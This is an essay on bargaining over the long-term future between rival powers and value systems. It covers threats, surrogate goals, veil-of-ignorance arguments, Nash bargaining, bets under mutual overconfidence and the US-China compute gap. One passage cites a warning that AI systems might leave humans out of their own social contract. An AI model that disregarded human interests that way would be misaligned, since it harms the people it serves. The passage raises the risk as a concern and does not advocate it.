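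The risk of threats is a serious objection to dividing the future, because a party that has prevailed completely has nobody left to extort. It matters most to people who mainly want to prevent terrible outcomes, since they have the most to fear from threats and less to gain from trade. Tomasik, who is one of them, still thought a future without compromise could be many times worse than one with it. A winner with the wrong values might cause enormous suffering without threatening anyone. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of which danger is greater. Forethought says it hasn't looked closely into threats and that little has been published about them, partly because writers worry that spreading the ideas makes threats more likely.

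One possible reply to a threat is to commit in advance never to give in. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, allows that this might work, but warns that extortionists may punish anyone who commits this way, to discourage others. Threats are also hard to tell from offers of trade, because the difference depends on what the other side would have done otherwise. Firm commitments can also conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that, before either can see what the other has done, each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of the same resource.

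Baumann proposes giving an agent a surrogate goal, a strong new desire to prevent something harmless. Suppose Alice comes to care intensely that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist who would have threatened her life now threatens to make the sphere, and if he carries out the threat, he produces only a useless ball of metal. Alice may still pay him, so the method reduces the harm from threats but doesn't stop the loss of resources. It also requires the extortionist to believe that her new goal is real and to find it about as attractive a target as the old one. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that each side may not know how attractive the other finds the two targets. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, apply the idea to agents built on large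 language models. In one of their examples, an agent wants to stop people burning money, so opponents threaten to burn money instead of threatening to harm what its owner cares about.

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats surrogate goals as one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Another example is a simulated war, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting if they fail to agree. The Center mentions single combat as a historical precedent. The main difficulty is that a party may demand more once failure would do less damage, and its rivals may stay out because they expect this. Researchers are still working out when each party would have its own reasons to join.

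The parties could also ban threats as part of the division. Forethought's March 2026 paper suggests that early deals could bar owners from using their shares in ways that others regard as serious wrongs. *Convergence and Compromise* expresses more doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last. A party that expects to gain from extortion has a reason to refuse, so agreement is more likely while the parties can't tell whether they will make threats or receive them.

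## What the veil of ignorance does and does not settle about shares

When an agreement would create a large surplus, both parties could accept a wide range of splits. If the US has an 80 percent chance of winning, the two logarithmic powers in the earlier example could agree on any US share from about 16 percent to more than 99 percent. Supporters of early agreements often say that the parties would make them behind a "veil of ignorance", and MacAskill and Moorhouse use the phrase as the heading for their own case. The phrase comes from an argument in political philosophy about which terms are fair. How much of that argument applies here depends on what the parties don't know.

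### Three veils

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked what kind of society people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. According to a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, each chooser's expected wellbeing would equal the average of everyone's wellbeing, so a rational chooser would want that average to be as high as possible.

In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) imagined people who know even less. They don't know their class, talents, religion or moral beliefs, or the odds of ending up in any particular position. Rawls thought they would make the worst position in society as good as possible. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that everyone behind this veil has the same interests, so they would have nothing to bargain over and one person could choose for all of them.

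*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962), a founding work of the economic study of politics, starts with people who know exactly who they are and have to choose a rule for making collective decisions, such as the size of the majority needed to pass a law. According to *Constitutional Uncertainties*, each would like a high threshold for proposals they oppose and a low one for proposals they support, but they can't foresee which proposals will come up. They can expect to lose some votes and win others, so they have a reason to pick a rule they could accept whether they win or lose.

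The parties to an early division know their own values and roughly how likely they are to win. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) describes a similar situation in ordinary politics. Two regions must share the cost of a railway before a firm builds a factory in one of them. The legislators know which region they represent and share an estimate of where the factory will go. At even odds their positions are the same, but at 80 to 20 one region has much more reason to pay for the railway. A race for the future also happens only once, so the loser can't hope to do better in a later vote.

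Forethought calls this veil "partial" and suggests that the more evenly the parties share their ignorance, the closer their agreement will come to the one that is best for everyone collectively.

### Refusing to gamble with a faith

Rawls's argument for religious freedom is probably the closest thing in philosophy to the case for an early division. He imagines people choosing the principle that will govern religious and moral liberty in their society. They know they may have convictions they feel bound to honour, but not what those convictions are or whether most of their neighbours share them. Rawls concludes that they would choose equal liberty for everyone. He thinks nobody could agree to let the dominant doctrine suppress the others, even if they would probably end up in the majority, because taking that gamble would show that they didn't take their convictions seriously. They also wouldn't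 let their freedom depend on a calculation of total benefit, which might go against them, when they could guarantee it instead.

The parties would refuse to gamble even if they knew the odds. Rawls grants that the odds may be favourable but still rejects the gamble, because he thinks people regard religious and moral obligations as absolute and won't trade them for wealth or other benefits. A party with that attitude would give up a great deal for a guarantee that it could go on living by its own values, even if it had a 90 percent chance of winning. This part of the argument supports a secure minimum for every party.

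The case for equality depends on ignorance. Rawls allows that people might sensibly accept less than equal liberty under threat. A minority faith, for example, might agree to stay quiet in return for being left in peace if demanding more would bring repression it couldn't resist. He sets this case aside only because people behind his veil can't tell how strong any doctrine is. Parties to an early division can tell, so one with a 5 percent chance of winning is in much the same position as the quiet minority and has good reason to accept a small share. Rawls, however, would regard a settlement based on relative strength as a mere truce.

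Equal liberty also takes less from the strong than equal shares would, because one congregation's services don't stop another's, whereas a galaxy given to one party is usually lost to the rest. And some parties want more than to be left alone. Animal welfarists who want no wild animal to suffer anywhere lose something whenever deep ecologists run a galaxy their own way. Rawls considers a similar objection, that believers bound by divine law can't come to terms with other faiths at all. He replies that if they can agree on any principle, it must be equal liberty. This reply is more persuasive for people who don't yet know what they believe than for the welfarists, who do know and might prefer a smaller territory in exchange for a ban on suffering everywhere.

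### Four rules for dividing 10,000 units

In the two-power example, the US has an 80 percent chance of winning. With logarithmic values, the race is worth 3.2 to the US and 0.8 to China.

The parties could split everything equally, or in proportion to their chances of winning. They could also choose the division that maximizes the sum of the value each power receives. With logarithmic values, this again means 5,000 units each, because an extra unit adds more value for whichever side has less.

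The fourth rule, the Nash bargaining solution, is named after the mathematician John Nash. It measures how much each side gains over having no deal, and picks the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If the US gets *x* units, the product is

(log₁₀ x − 3.2) × (log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 0.8).

It peaks when *x* is about 7,848, which leaves China 2,152. The table also shows the results if each power values its units at the square root of their number.

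| Rule | Logarithmic values (US, China) | Square-root values (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Least each would accept | 1,585 and 6 | 6,432 and 433 |
| Equal shares | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 (US refuses) |
| Proportional to odds | 8,000 and 2,000 | 8,000 and 2,000 |
| Nash bargaining | 7,848 and 2,152 | 8,185 and 1,815 |
| Highest total value | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 (US refuses) |

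The refusals illustrate an objection in Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies how agents too far apart to communicate might still compromise. Treutlein argues against adding up the parties' values, even on a common scale, because the result can leave a party worse off than no deal would.

Choosing a common scale is itself a problem. Suppose the US had linear values and China logarithmic ones. Adding them up requires deciding how many extra units for the US count as much as a tenfold increase for China. If the answer is 1,000, the total is highest when China gets 434 units. If it is 10,000, China gets 4,343. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, illustrates the danger with Cookie Monster, who gets so much out of each cookie that maximising the total would mean devoting nearly everything to feeding him. Making the worst-off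 as well off as possible also has a problem case, Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and can absorb any amount of effort for almost no improvement.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a common scale that doesn't require comparing how strongly the parties feel. They score each outcome for each party by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the party likes less, then choose the outcome whose lower score is highest. If the possible outcomes are all the ways of dividing 10,000 units between two powers, and each power wants more, this gives them 5,000 each, whatever their odds of winning. That split may be a fair middle ground, but a power with square-root values and an 80 percent chance of winning would still refuse it.

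Nash bargaining doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying all of China's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same division still gives the largest product. The rule does need a starting point for each party, which here is the value of the race to that party. Garrabrant considers Nash bargaining a good default when there is no principled way to compare how much different people gain.

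In the logarithmic case, the Nash split is close to the odds. It makes the ratio of the two shares the inverse of the ratio of the two gains. China gains about 3.6 times as much as the US, mainly because it escapes an 80 percent chance of ruin while the US escapes a 20 percent chance, so its share is smaller by the same factor. As the gap between winning and losing grows, this factor approaches 80/20, or 4, and the Nash split approaches the proportional one.

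Under Nash bargaining, a party gets more if it seems not to fear defeat. At even odds, a power with logarithmic values gets half of everything against a rival like itself, but only about 14 percent against a rival with linear values. Each side therefore has a reason to pretend that it doesn't mind risk. Each can also gain by making defeat worse for the other. If the US could commit to leaving a beaten China with a hundredth of a unit, the US's Nash share at odds of 80 to 20 would rise from 78 to 85 percent. Treutlein discusses a version of the rule in which parties choose their fallback actions to improve their bargaining position, and shows that someone can end up worse off than if each side had pursued its own aims.

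Proportional shares are harder to manipulate in these ways because they depend only on the odds. They also guarantee each party the average outcome of its gamble (apart from the single unit a loser would keep), which a party with diminishing returns always prefers to the gamble itself. If the parties agree on the odds, the proportional split looks like the safest starting point.

Dividing the future into shares can still miss gains from more imaginative compromises. Tomasik applies Nash bargaining to deep ecologists and animal welfarists, with the ecologists 80 percent likely to win. On his assumptions about how far their aims conflict, the ecologists get an outcome they value at about 88 percent of total victory, and the welfarists get one they value at about 34 percent. Tomasik also points out that the parties could settle on a different division. Once both sides expect another division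 in the acceptable range, neither can gain by demanding more, because the deal would fail.

### Those without a seat

The range of divisions that both powers would accept depends on how strong each is. Kis recalls that Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a principle of justice. China has about four times as many people as the US. Someone behind Harsanyi's veil with diminishing returns, who might turn out to be any citizen of either country, would want the same amount for every person. That would give China about 80 percent, compared with 22 percent under Nash bargaining. Nearly four fifths of humanity lives in neither country and would get nothing under either division. Treutlein shows, in a more general setting, that a deal between two parties can even leave a third worse off than no deal would.

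If values are logarithmic, even a party with a 1 percent chance of winning would get about 1.5 percent of the total under Nash bargaining, or some 150 million of the 10 billion reachable galaxies. But parties with no chance of winning, such as animals and people who haven't been born, have nothing to bargain with. *Longtermism and animals* notes that discussions of the long-term future too often overlook animals altogether.

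Tomasik accepts that bargains are "necessarily weighted by power" and sees no way to avoid this. He replies that the parties' own values can still count every organism equally, even though the bargain doesn't. People who care about animals can use their share to help them, and even a small share may achieve a lot. In one of his examples, many factions want to run computer programs that suffer as they learn. Those who want to prevent this could offer the others stars and planets in exchange for using programs that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. If the switch took 1 percent of everyone else's resources, a party with 1.5 percent of the total could compensate them.

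This helps only those whom some party to the negotiation cares about, and only as much as that party can spare. It might protect elephants better than insects. Future people may do somewhat better, because most parties care about their own descendants. The people behind Rawls's veil do too, and he says they should secure for their children the things those children will want whatever else they want. But each party in a real negotiation has much less reason to protect the descendants of its rivals, or of groups with no representative.

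Defenders of a thicker veil would have the parties choose terms as if they didn't know their own strength. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers choosing the principles that AI should follow from behind a veil that hides people's moral beliefs and their place in society. It suggests that, on a global scale, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

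Nobody can actually forget that they are ahead. Rawls distinguished his theory from Buchanan and Tullock's because he wanted to describe a just constitution, while they asked which one people would adopt. Kis adds that an imagined agreement can guide real people only if they already want to treat each other fairly. A government that doesn't want this has no reason to act as if it were weaker than it is.

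With logarithmic values, a US government that wanted to be fair could give China as many as 8,415 of the 10,000 units and still prefer the deal to the race. An equal amount for every citizen, which would give China 8,000 units, would leave both powers better off than no deal. With square-root values, the US could give China at most 3,568 units, and giving more for the sake of fairness would leave it worse off than racing.

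A thicker veil also leaves open who is behind it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that people who try the thought experiment rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow, and warns that AI systems might leave humans out of their own social contract in the same way. Garrabrant raises the related difficulty that an equal chance of being anyone makes little sense when it is uncertain who will exist. Kis's main objection is to Rawls's assumption that everyone wants more of certain basic goods whatever their aims. Kis doubts that any list of goods to be divided can be neutral in this way. For example, an equal share of galaxies would suit someone who wants to fill them with happy people much better than someone who wants them left alone.

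### What people choose without knowing their place

Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, question whether choices behind a veil have any special moral authority. For any distribution of income, there is an amount that a person would like just as much if they alone received it and everyone else got nothing. A choice behind the veil is then a choice between lotteries over such amounts. For people who are neither extremely spiteful nor extremely altruistic, they prove that these choices follow entirely from attitudes to risk and to other people. A perfectly selfish person would choose behind a veil as they would choose insurance, considering only the risk to their own income.

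In *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported experiments in which groups of five discussed four rules for distributing income. The rules were to maximize the lowest income, as Rawls proposed, to maximize the average, to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, or to maximize the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. After each group chose a rule, the experimenters assigned its members to income classes at random and paid them accordingly. More than three quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose Rawls's rule. The part of Rawls's argument about religion that still holds when the odds are known supports a similar conclusion, a secure minimum but not equality.

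Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, each participant joined three computer players in a game about harvesting trees, where some players had dense fields and others sparse ones. An AI assistant could either concentrate on the dense fields, which raised the group's total harvest, or help the worst-off players. Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did know. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. Participants who didn't know their field were also more likely to cite fairness as a reason for their choice and to stand by it after learning their position.

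This suggests that a veil can make people think more about fairness as well as making them cautious. It is weaker evidence about great powers, because participants behind the veil all faced the same uncertainty, whereas a government with an 80 percent chance of winning already knows that a generous rule will probably reduce its share.

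## When each side expects to win

Most of the calculations so far assume that the parties agree on the odds. If the US has an 80 percent chance of prevailing, China accepts that its own chance is 20 percent and settles for less. But real rivals may each believe they are the favourite. Tomasik lists this among the possible reasons compromise is rarer than one might expect, even among animals. Two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid injury, but neither will agree if both expect to win.

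### How much confidence a deal can survive

Suppose the US and China each put their own chance of winning at 80 percent. If both have linear values, each wants at least 80 percent of everything. Their demands add up to 160 percent, so no division can satisfy both. With the logarithmic values of the earlier example, each would accept 1,585 of the 10,000 units. Together they need only about 32 percent of the total, so a deal is still easy.

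Let *q* be the chance of winning that each side gives itself. Since the two sides have the same values and the same confidence, an equal split is the easiest division to agree on, but each side will accept it only if its certainty equivalent is no more than half the total *R*. If we ignore the little a loser would keep, a linear party's certainty equivalent is qR, so a deal is possible only up to a limit of q = 50 percent. A party with square-root values values the race at q√R, the same as a guaranteed q²R. Setting q² = 1/2 gives a limit of 70.7 percent. For the logarithmic powers, the limit is about 92.5 percent, the same point at which a favourite would refuse an equal split when both sides agree on the odds. If the loser kept 100 units instead of one, this limit would fall to about 85 percent.

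The danger of racing raises these limits a little. With the earlier 10 percent risk of mutual destruction, two linear parties could each be up to 55.6 percent confident of winning and still accept equal shares.

Disagreement also weakens the case for settling early. The proof that waiting shrinks the surplus assumed that both sides agree on the odds, so neither could expect them to move in its favour. When they disagree, each side expects new evidence to move the other's estimate towards its own. Suppose both powers are waiting for a test that will point to the eventual winner three times out of four. China currently gives the US a 20 percent chance. The US, confident that the test will favour it, expects China's estimate to rise to about 31 percent on average. China expects the same of the US. Both therefore have a reason to hold out for a better offer next year, even though at least one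 of them is wrong about the odds.

### Betting instead of insuring

Parties who disagree about the odds can also do better, by their own reckoning, than any fixed division. They can sign a contract that gives more to whoever wins. Suppose the contract gives the winner a share *x* and the loser 1 − *x*. Each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of receiving *x*, so each wants to maximise

0.8 × u(x) + 0.2 × u(1 − x).

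With logarithmic values, this is largest when 0.8/x = 0.2/(1 − x), which gives *x* = 0.8. Each side gets 80 percent if it wins and 20 percent if it loses. Each side values this deal as much as a guaranteed 6,063 units, compared with the 5,000 it would get from an equal split. The two sides' valuations add up to more than 12,000 units, though only 10,000 are available.

| Values | Highest confidence at which equal shares work | Combined demand if each is 80 percent sure | Winner's and loser's shares under the preferred contract |
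|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 percent | 160 percent | 100 and 0 |
| Square-root | 70.7 percent | 128 percent | 94 and 6 |
| Logarithmic | 92.5 percent | 32 percent | 80 and 20 |

The square-root case is the most encouraging. When each party is 80 percent confident of winning, they can't agree on any fixed division, but both would sign a contract that leaves the loser 6 percent, because each values that contract as much as a guaranteed 6,800 units and the race as much as 6,432. As confidence rises, equal shares become unacceptable well before a small share for the loser does. Linear parties would agree that the winner takes everything, which is what would have happened without a contract.

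A serious drawback of these contracts is that they reward winning, whereas a fixed division gives neither side extra resources for it. Under the 80/20 contract, 60 percent of everything depends on who wins, so both sides have nearly as much reason to race as before. They could settle the bet on an earlier sign, such as which country first builds a certain kind of AI system, but then they would race to build it.

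### Why a joint plan shifts towards the better predictor

This tendency to bet is quite general. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players who jointly build a machine to act for them. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. A design that follows Harsanyi gives each player's values a fixed weight and has the machine maximise the weighted total. Critch proved that this works in general only if the players have the same beliefs. Otherwise, the weights have to change as the machine makes observations.

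At each step, the machine estimates how good an action would be for each player using that player's own beliefs. It then multiplies the result by that player's current priority, which is

w(j) × P(j)(observations so far).

Here w(j) is player *j*'s starting weight and P(j) is the probability *j* assigned in advance to what the machine has since observed. A player whose predictions come true gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its forecasts.

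Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If their robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can give them both an expected 27.

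The 80/20 contract is a simple case of the same theorem. The US gave a US victory a probability of 0.8, and China gave it 0.2. If the weights start equal and the US wins, they become 0.8 and 0.2, and parties with logarithmic values receive shares equal to their weights. More observations can make the shift extreme. If a joint AI system watches three separate milestones, each of which the US thought 80 percent likely and China 20 percent, and all three happen, the weights become 64 to 1 and China's share is about 1.5 percent.

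Critch says explicitly that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a good agreement, because a machine that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. Critch and Russell hoped that shared AI systems would give nations an alternative to an arms race, and that settling bets openly would make joint ownership more attractive. They add the condition that the owners must still be willing to keep the contract after its bets are settled. A government that expected an 80 percent share and ends up with 1.5 percent may be unwilling to.

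### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Much of the appeal of an early division comes from the claim that every party expects to gain by its own judgment. Both sides of a bet also expect to gain, even though the beliefs that make the bet attractive can't all be true.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, argues that when people prefer the same option for incompatible reasons, their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to favour it. This holds even if they all reason impeccably from their own beliefs. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. Similarly, two linear parties who each put their chance of winning at 80 percent both prefer the race to an equal split.

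Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, look for a way to reject such bets without rejecting useful insurance. They start with two trades that are mathematically identical. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap. In the other, Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Only the bet requires someone to be mistaken, because Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil.

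Banning every deal between people with different beliefs would go too far. In a third example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, who thinks the chance is 30 percent, puts up $1 million for half the profits. Both would still want the deal if Barry shared Agnes's optimism. Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a change as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and there is also some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it.

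An equal split between the two overconfident powers with logarithmic utility passes this test. Both prefer it to the race, and they still would if they agreed that the odds were even. The 80/20 contract also passes when the alternative is no deal, since it too protects the loser, but it fails when the alternative is an equal split. Moving from guaranteed shares to shares that depend on the winner adds risk without creating any resources, and Gilboa and colleagues prove that no shared belief can make such a pure bet attractive to everyone.

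If the true odds are even, the 80/20 contract is worth √(8,000 × 2,000) = 4,000 units to each power. That is 1,000 fewer than an equal split would give, though each side thinks it has gained about 1,000.

Some decision theorists treat probabilities as only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices, so to them a difference in beliefs is no more suspect than a difference in tastes. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but don't share it, because people argue about whether a probability is reasonable in a way they don't argue about tastes. Their own test is deliberately mild. It denies only that moving from the equal split to the contract makes everyone better off. It doesn't say that the powers should choose the equal split, which both would reject in favor of the contract.

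Forethought avoids the problem by arguing only for deals that don't depend on disagreement about the odds. This simplifies its argument for early agreements, but governments that do disagree may still prefer a bet.

### Bringing the estimates together

The obvious remedy is to compare evidence. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior beliefs can't agree to disagree. If each knows the other's current probability for an event, knows that the other knows, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. This holds because each side's confidence is evidence for the other. If the US learns that China, having seen things the US hasn't, still expects to win, the US should become less confident, and China can then learn from that reaction.

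Aumann's agreement theorem requires that both sides start from a common prior, update rationally and can trust each other's stated estimates. Governments with different histories and ideologies may not share a prior, and they have little reason to believe each other's announcements. Gilboa and colleagues treat the huge volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people keep disagreeing in practice. Critch's theorem applies to any disagreement that remains once both players know each other's beliefs and neither wants to change their mind.

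Before that point, the parties can trade information. Critch suggests that if Bob has seen things Alice hasn't, Alice might accept less control over the joint machine in return for what he knows. Similarly, a great power could offer a larger share to a rival that opened its laboratories to inspection. But the inspection might reveal what makes the rival dangerous, and the rival may prefer to keep its advantage.

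A party often gains by overstating its strength. If the future is divided in proportion to each side's odds of winning, convincing the other side that your odds are ten percentage points higher gets you another tenth of the reachable universe. Critch points out that a player can also get better terms by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal. Tomasik gives a smaller example from domestic politics, where charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate could each give a cause they both support some of the money they now spend cancelling each other out. But each may overrate its own effectiveness, or at least want to appear confident, and the weaker one won't want to admit that its dollars count for less.

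Countries also have reasons to hide their strength. If a country revealed a secret breakthrough, its rival might copy it, tighten export controls or attack before the lead became decisive. This country can't easily get a fair deal, because asking for a share that reflects its real strength looks like bluffing unless it offers proof, and offering proof may lose it the advantage.

Independent forecasters could help, because neither side controls what they publish. The parties might even tie their shares to an outside estimate, but they would first have to agree on a forecaster, and each side would favour one that gave it high odds of winning. Public evidence also reveals some sources of strength better than others. Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling towers but not how good the models inside are.

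### Who is ahead in late 2026

The US leads China on most public measures of AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Huawei's site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page lists the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

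An American official could find many other reasons for confidence. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up. The best American models also seem to be extending their lead over Chinese ones, which Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, puts at nine months, up from three to six. That is only one commentator's figure, but Parekh also describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to cut off China's access to smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and to stop the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. If AI progress is accelerating, a nine-month lead could be a much bigger advantage than it sounds.

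A Chinese official could read much of the same evidence differently. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and Horinger, the Chinese site, draws 170. Measured by electricity, Horinger is 18 percent as large rather than 7 percent, and the rest of the gap comes from weaker chips. China has energy to spare, and its huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). If chips improve faster than the US can build power stations, the advantage could move to China.

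Chip forecasts can support optimism on either side. Optimists in Beijing could cite Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Epoch also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, which supports optimism in Washington.

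Comparing two sites also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the November restrictions. The United States could also loosen its export policy again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. A Chinese planner who expects such a loosening could reasonably discount today's gap.

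Some of the most important evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript about the AI company DeepSeek and its hardware, along with the claim that another company, Meituan, trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. If such claims are true, American estimates of Chinese capability may be too low, but a side that gains by looking strong has reason to exaggerate.

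None of these measures gives the probability that either country will prevail, and public data don't reveal what either government privately believes. Mutual overconfidence is a risk that hasn't been confirmed. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the US. They may have been candid, or may have seen an advantage in appearing weak.

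Suppose the US puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and China puts its own at 40 percent. With linear values, they would together need 120 percent of the total, so they couldn't agree on any fixed division. With square-root values, the US would insist on about 64 percent and China on about 16. The US would refuse an equal split, but both would accept 70 percent for the US and 30 for China.

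## Winning power and being proved right

So far, winning has meant gaining power. But people who ask which values will win the long-term future sometimes mean which values would turn out to be right. A value system is vindicated if extended moral reflection would find it correct, whoever holds power. A party can prevail without being vindicated. Someone who fears being wrong needs a different kind of protection than someone who fears losing power.

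### Four ways a contest can end

Suppose that either Tomasik's animal welfarists or his deep ecologists are right about wild nature, but not both. Their contest can then end in four ways.

| | The welfarists are right | The ecologists are right |
|---|---|---|
| **The welfarists prevail** | They end the suffering of wild animals, as they should | They dismantle ecosystems that were worth keeping |
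| **The ecologists prevail** | They preserve suffering that they should have ended | They keep ecosystems wild, as they should |

Whether the welfarists should want a guaranteed share depends on what they care about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses a philosophical distinction between wanting to promote the good *de re* and *de dicto*. Someone who wants to promote the good *de re* wants a particular thing, such as an end to animal suffering, and would still want it if they learned that something else was better, while someone who wants to promote it *de dicto* wants whatever is best and would pursue the better thing instead.

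For welfarists with the first attitude, only the rows of the table matter. A deal hurts them if they win power and helps them if they lose, whoever is right. The insurance argument was about parties like these.

For welfarists who want whatever is best, the value of the deal also depends on whether they are right. If they win and are right, the ecologists' share is wasted. If they win and are wrong, that share is the only part of the future that goes well. If they lose and are right, their own share saves part of the future. But if they lose and are wrong, their guaranteed share takes galaxies away from people who would have used them properly.

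### What a share is worth to someone who might be wrong

Suppose the welfarists have an 80 percent chance of winning and are 90 percent confident that they are right, and that their chance of winning doesn't depend on whether they are right. In a race, the correct view gets everything if the side that holds it wins, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. If the parties instead divide the future 80 to 20, the correct view gets 80 percent with probability 0.9 and 20 percent with probability 0.1, which also averages 74 percent.

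So if twice the resources would do twice as much good in the right hands, welfarists who want whatever is best gain nothing from the division. If the good done rises only with the square root of the resources, the division achieves on average 85 percent of the best possible outcome, compared with 74 percent for the race. In that case, the usual argument for insurance still holds, even for people who worry about being wrong.

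But these welfarists could ask for something better than a share, an agreement that the winner will give everything to whichever view reflection shows to be correct. Even if this sometimes failed and gave everything to the wrong view, the welfarists would prefer it to the division as long as it worked more than 74 percent of the time, or 85 percent with square-root returns. Ecologists who were just as sure of their own view, but had only a 20 percent chance of winning, would prefer the agreement to a race if it worked more than 26 percent of the time.

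Both sides might sign because each expects the verdict to favor it, and the agreement would then resemble the bets between overconfident powers. But parties who want whatever is best would also sign if they agreed that each view was 50 percent likely to be right, provided the process was better than chance at identifying the right one. Under the same conditions, parties who only want their present aims would be risking everything at even odds.

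But a winner would control the reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians today choose advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. The winner's AI advisers could play the same role. There might also be what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "epistemic black holes", ideas so catchy that anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them and stop looking further. If one party controls everything and adopts such an idea, nobody else has the resources to do better.

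The winner might also reject an honest verdict. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's. You would probably buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people would similarly disregard the advice of their more reflective selves, and that hearing the arguments might not help. They compare explaining those arguments to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

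These are good reasons to want guaranteed shares even if you care more about being right than about winning. A rival with its own territory and advisers can keep reflecting after the winner has stopped. It also helps to assign the share to the party rather than to its current view, so that welfarists who change their minds can use their galaxies differently. The parties could also divide half of the future now and leave the other half to the verdict.

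### Whether reflection would converge

The last calculation depends on there being one verdict to reach. Some people who read a draft of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator, given good conditions, would probably work out what is valuable and come to want it. If they are right, it matters much less who wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, and were surprised by how many readers held this view.

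Moral reflection can be compared to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together. If they keep going for 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their agreement today is weak evidence of where they would end up. Advanced technology might widen the gap, since people could alter their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

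Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Trade, or the success of liberal societies in a post-industrial economy, may likewise have done a lot to spread liberal values. Those influences might disappear once human labour has no economic value.

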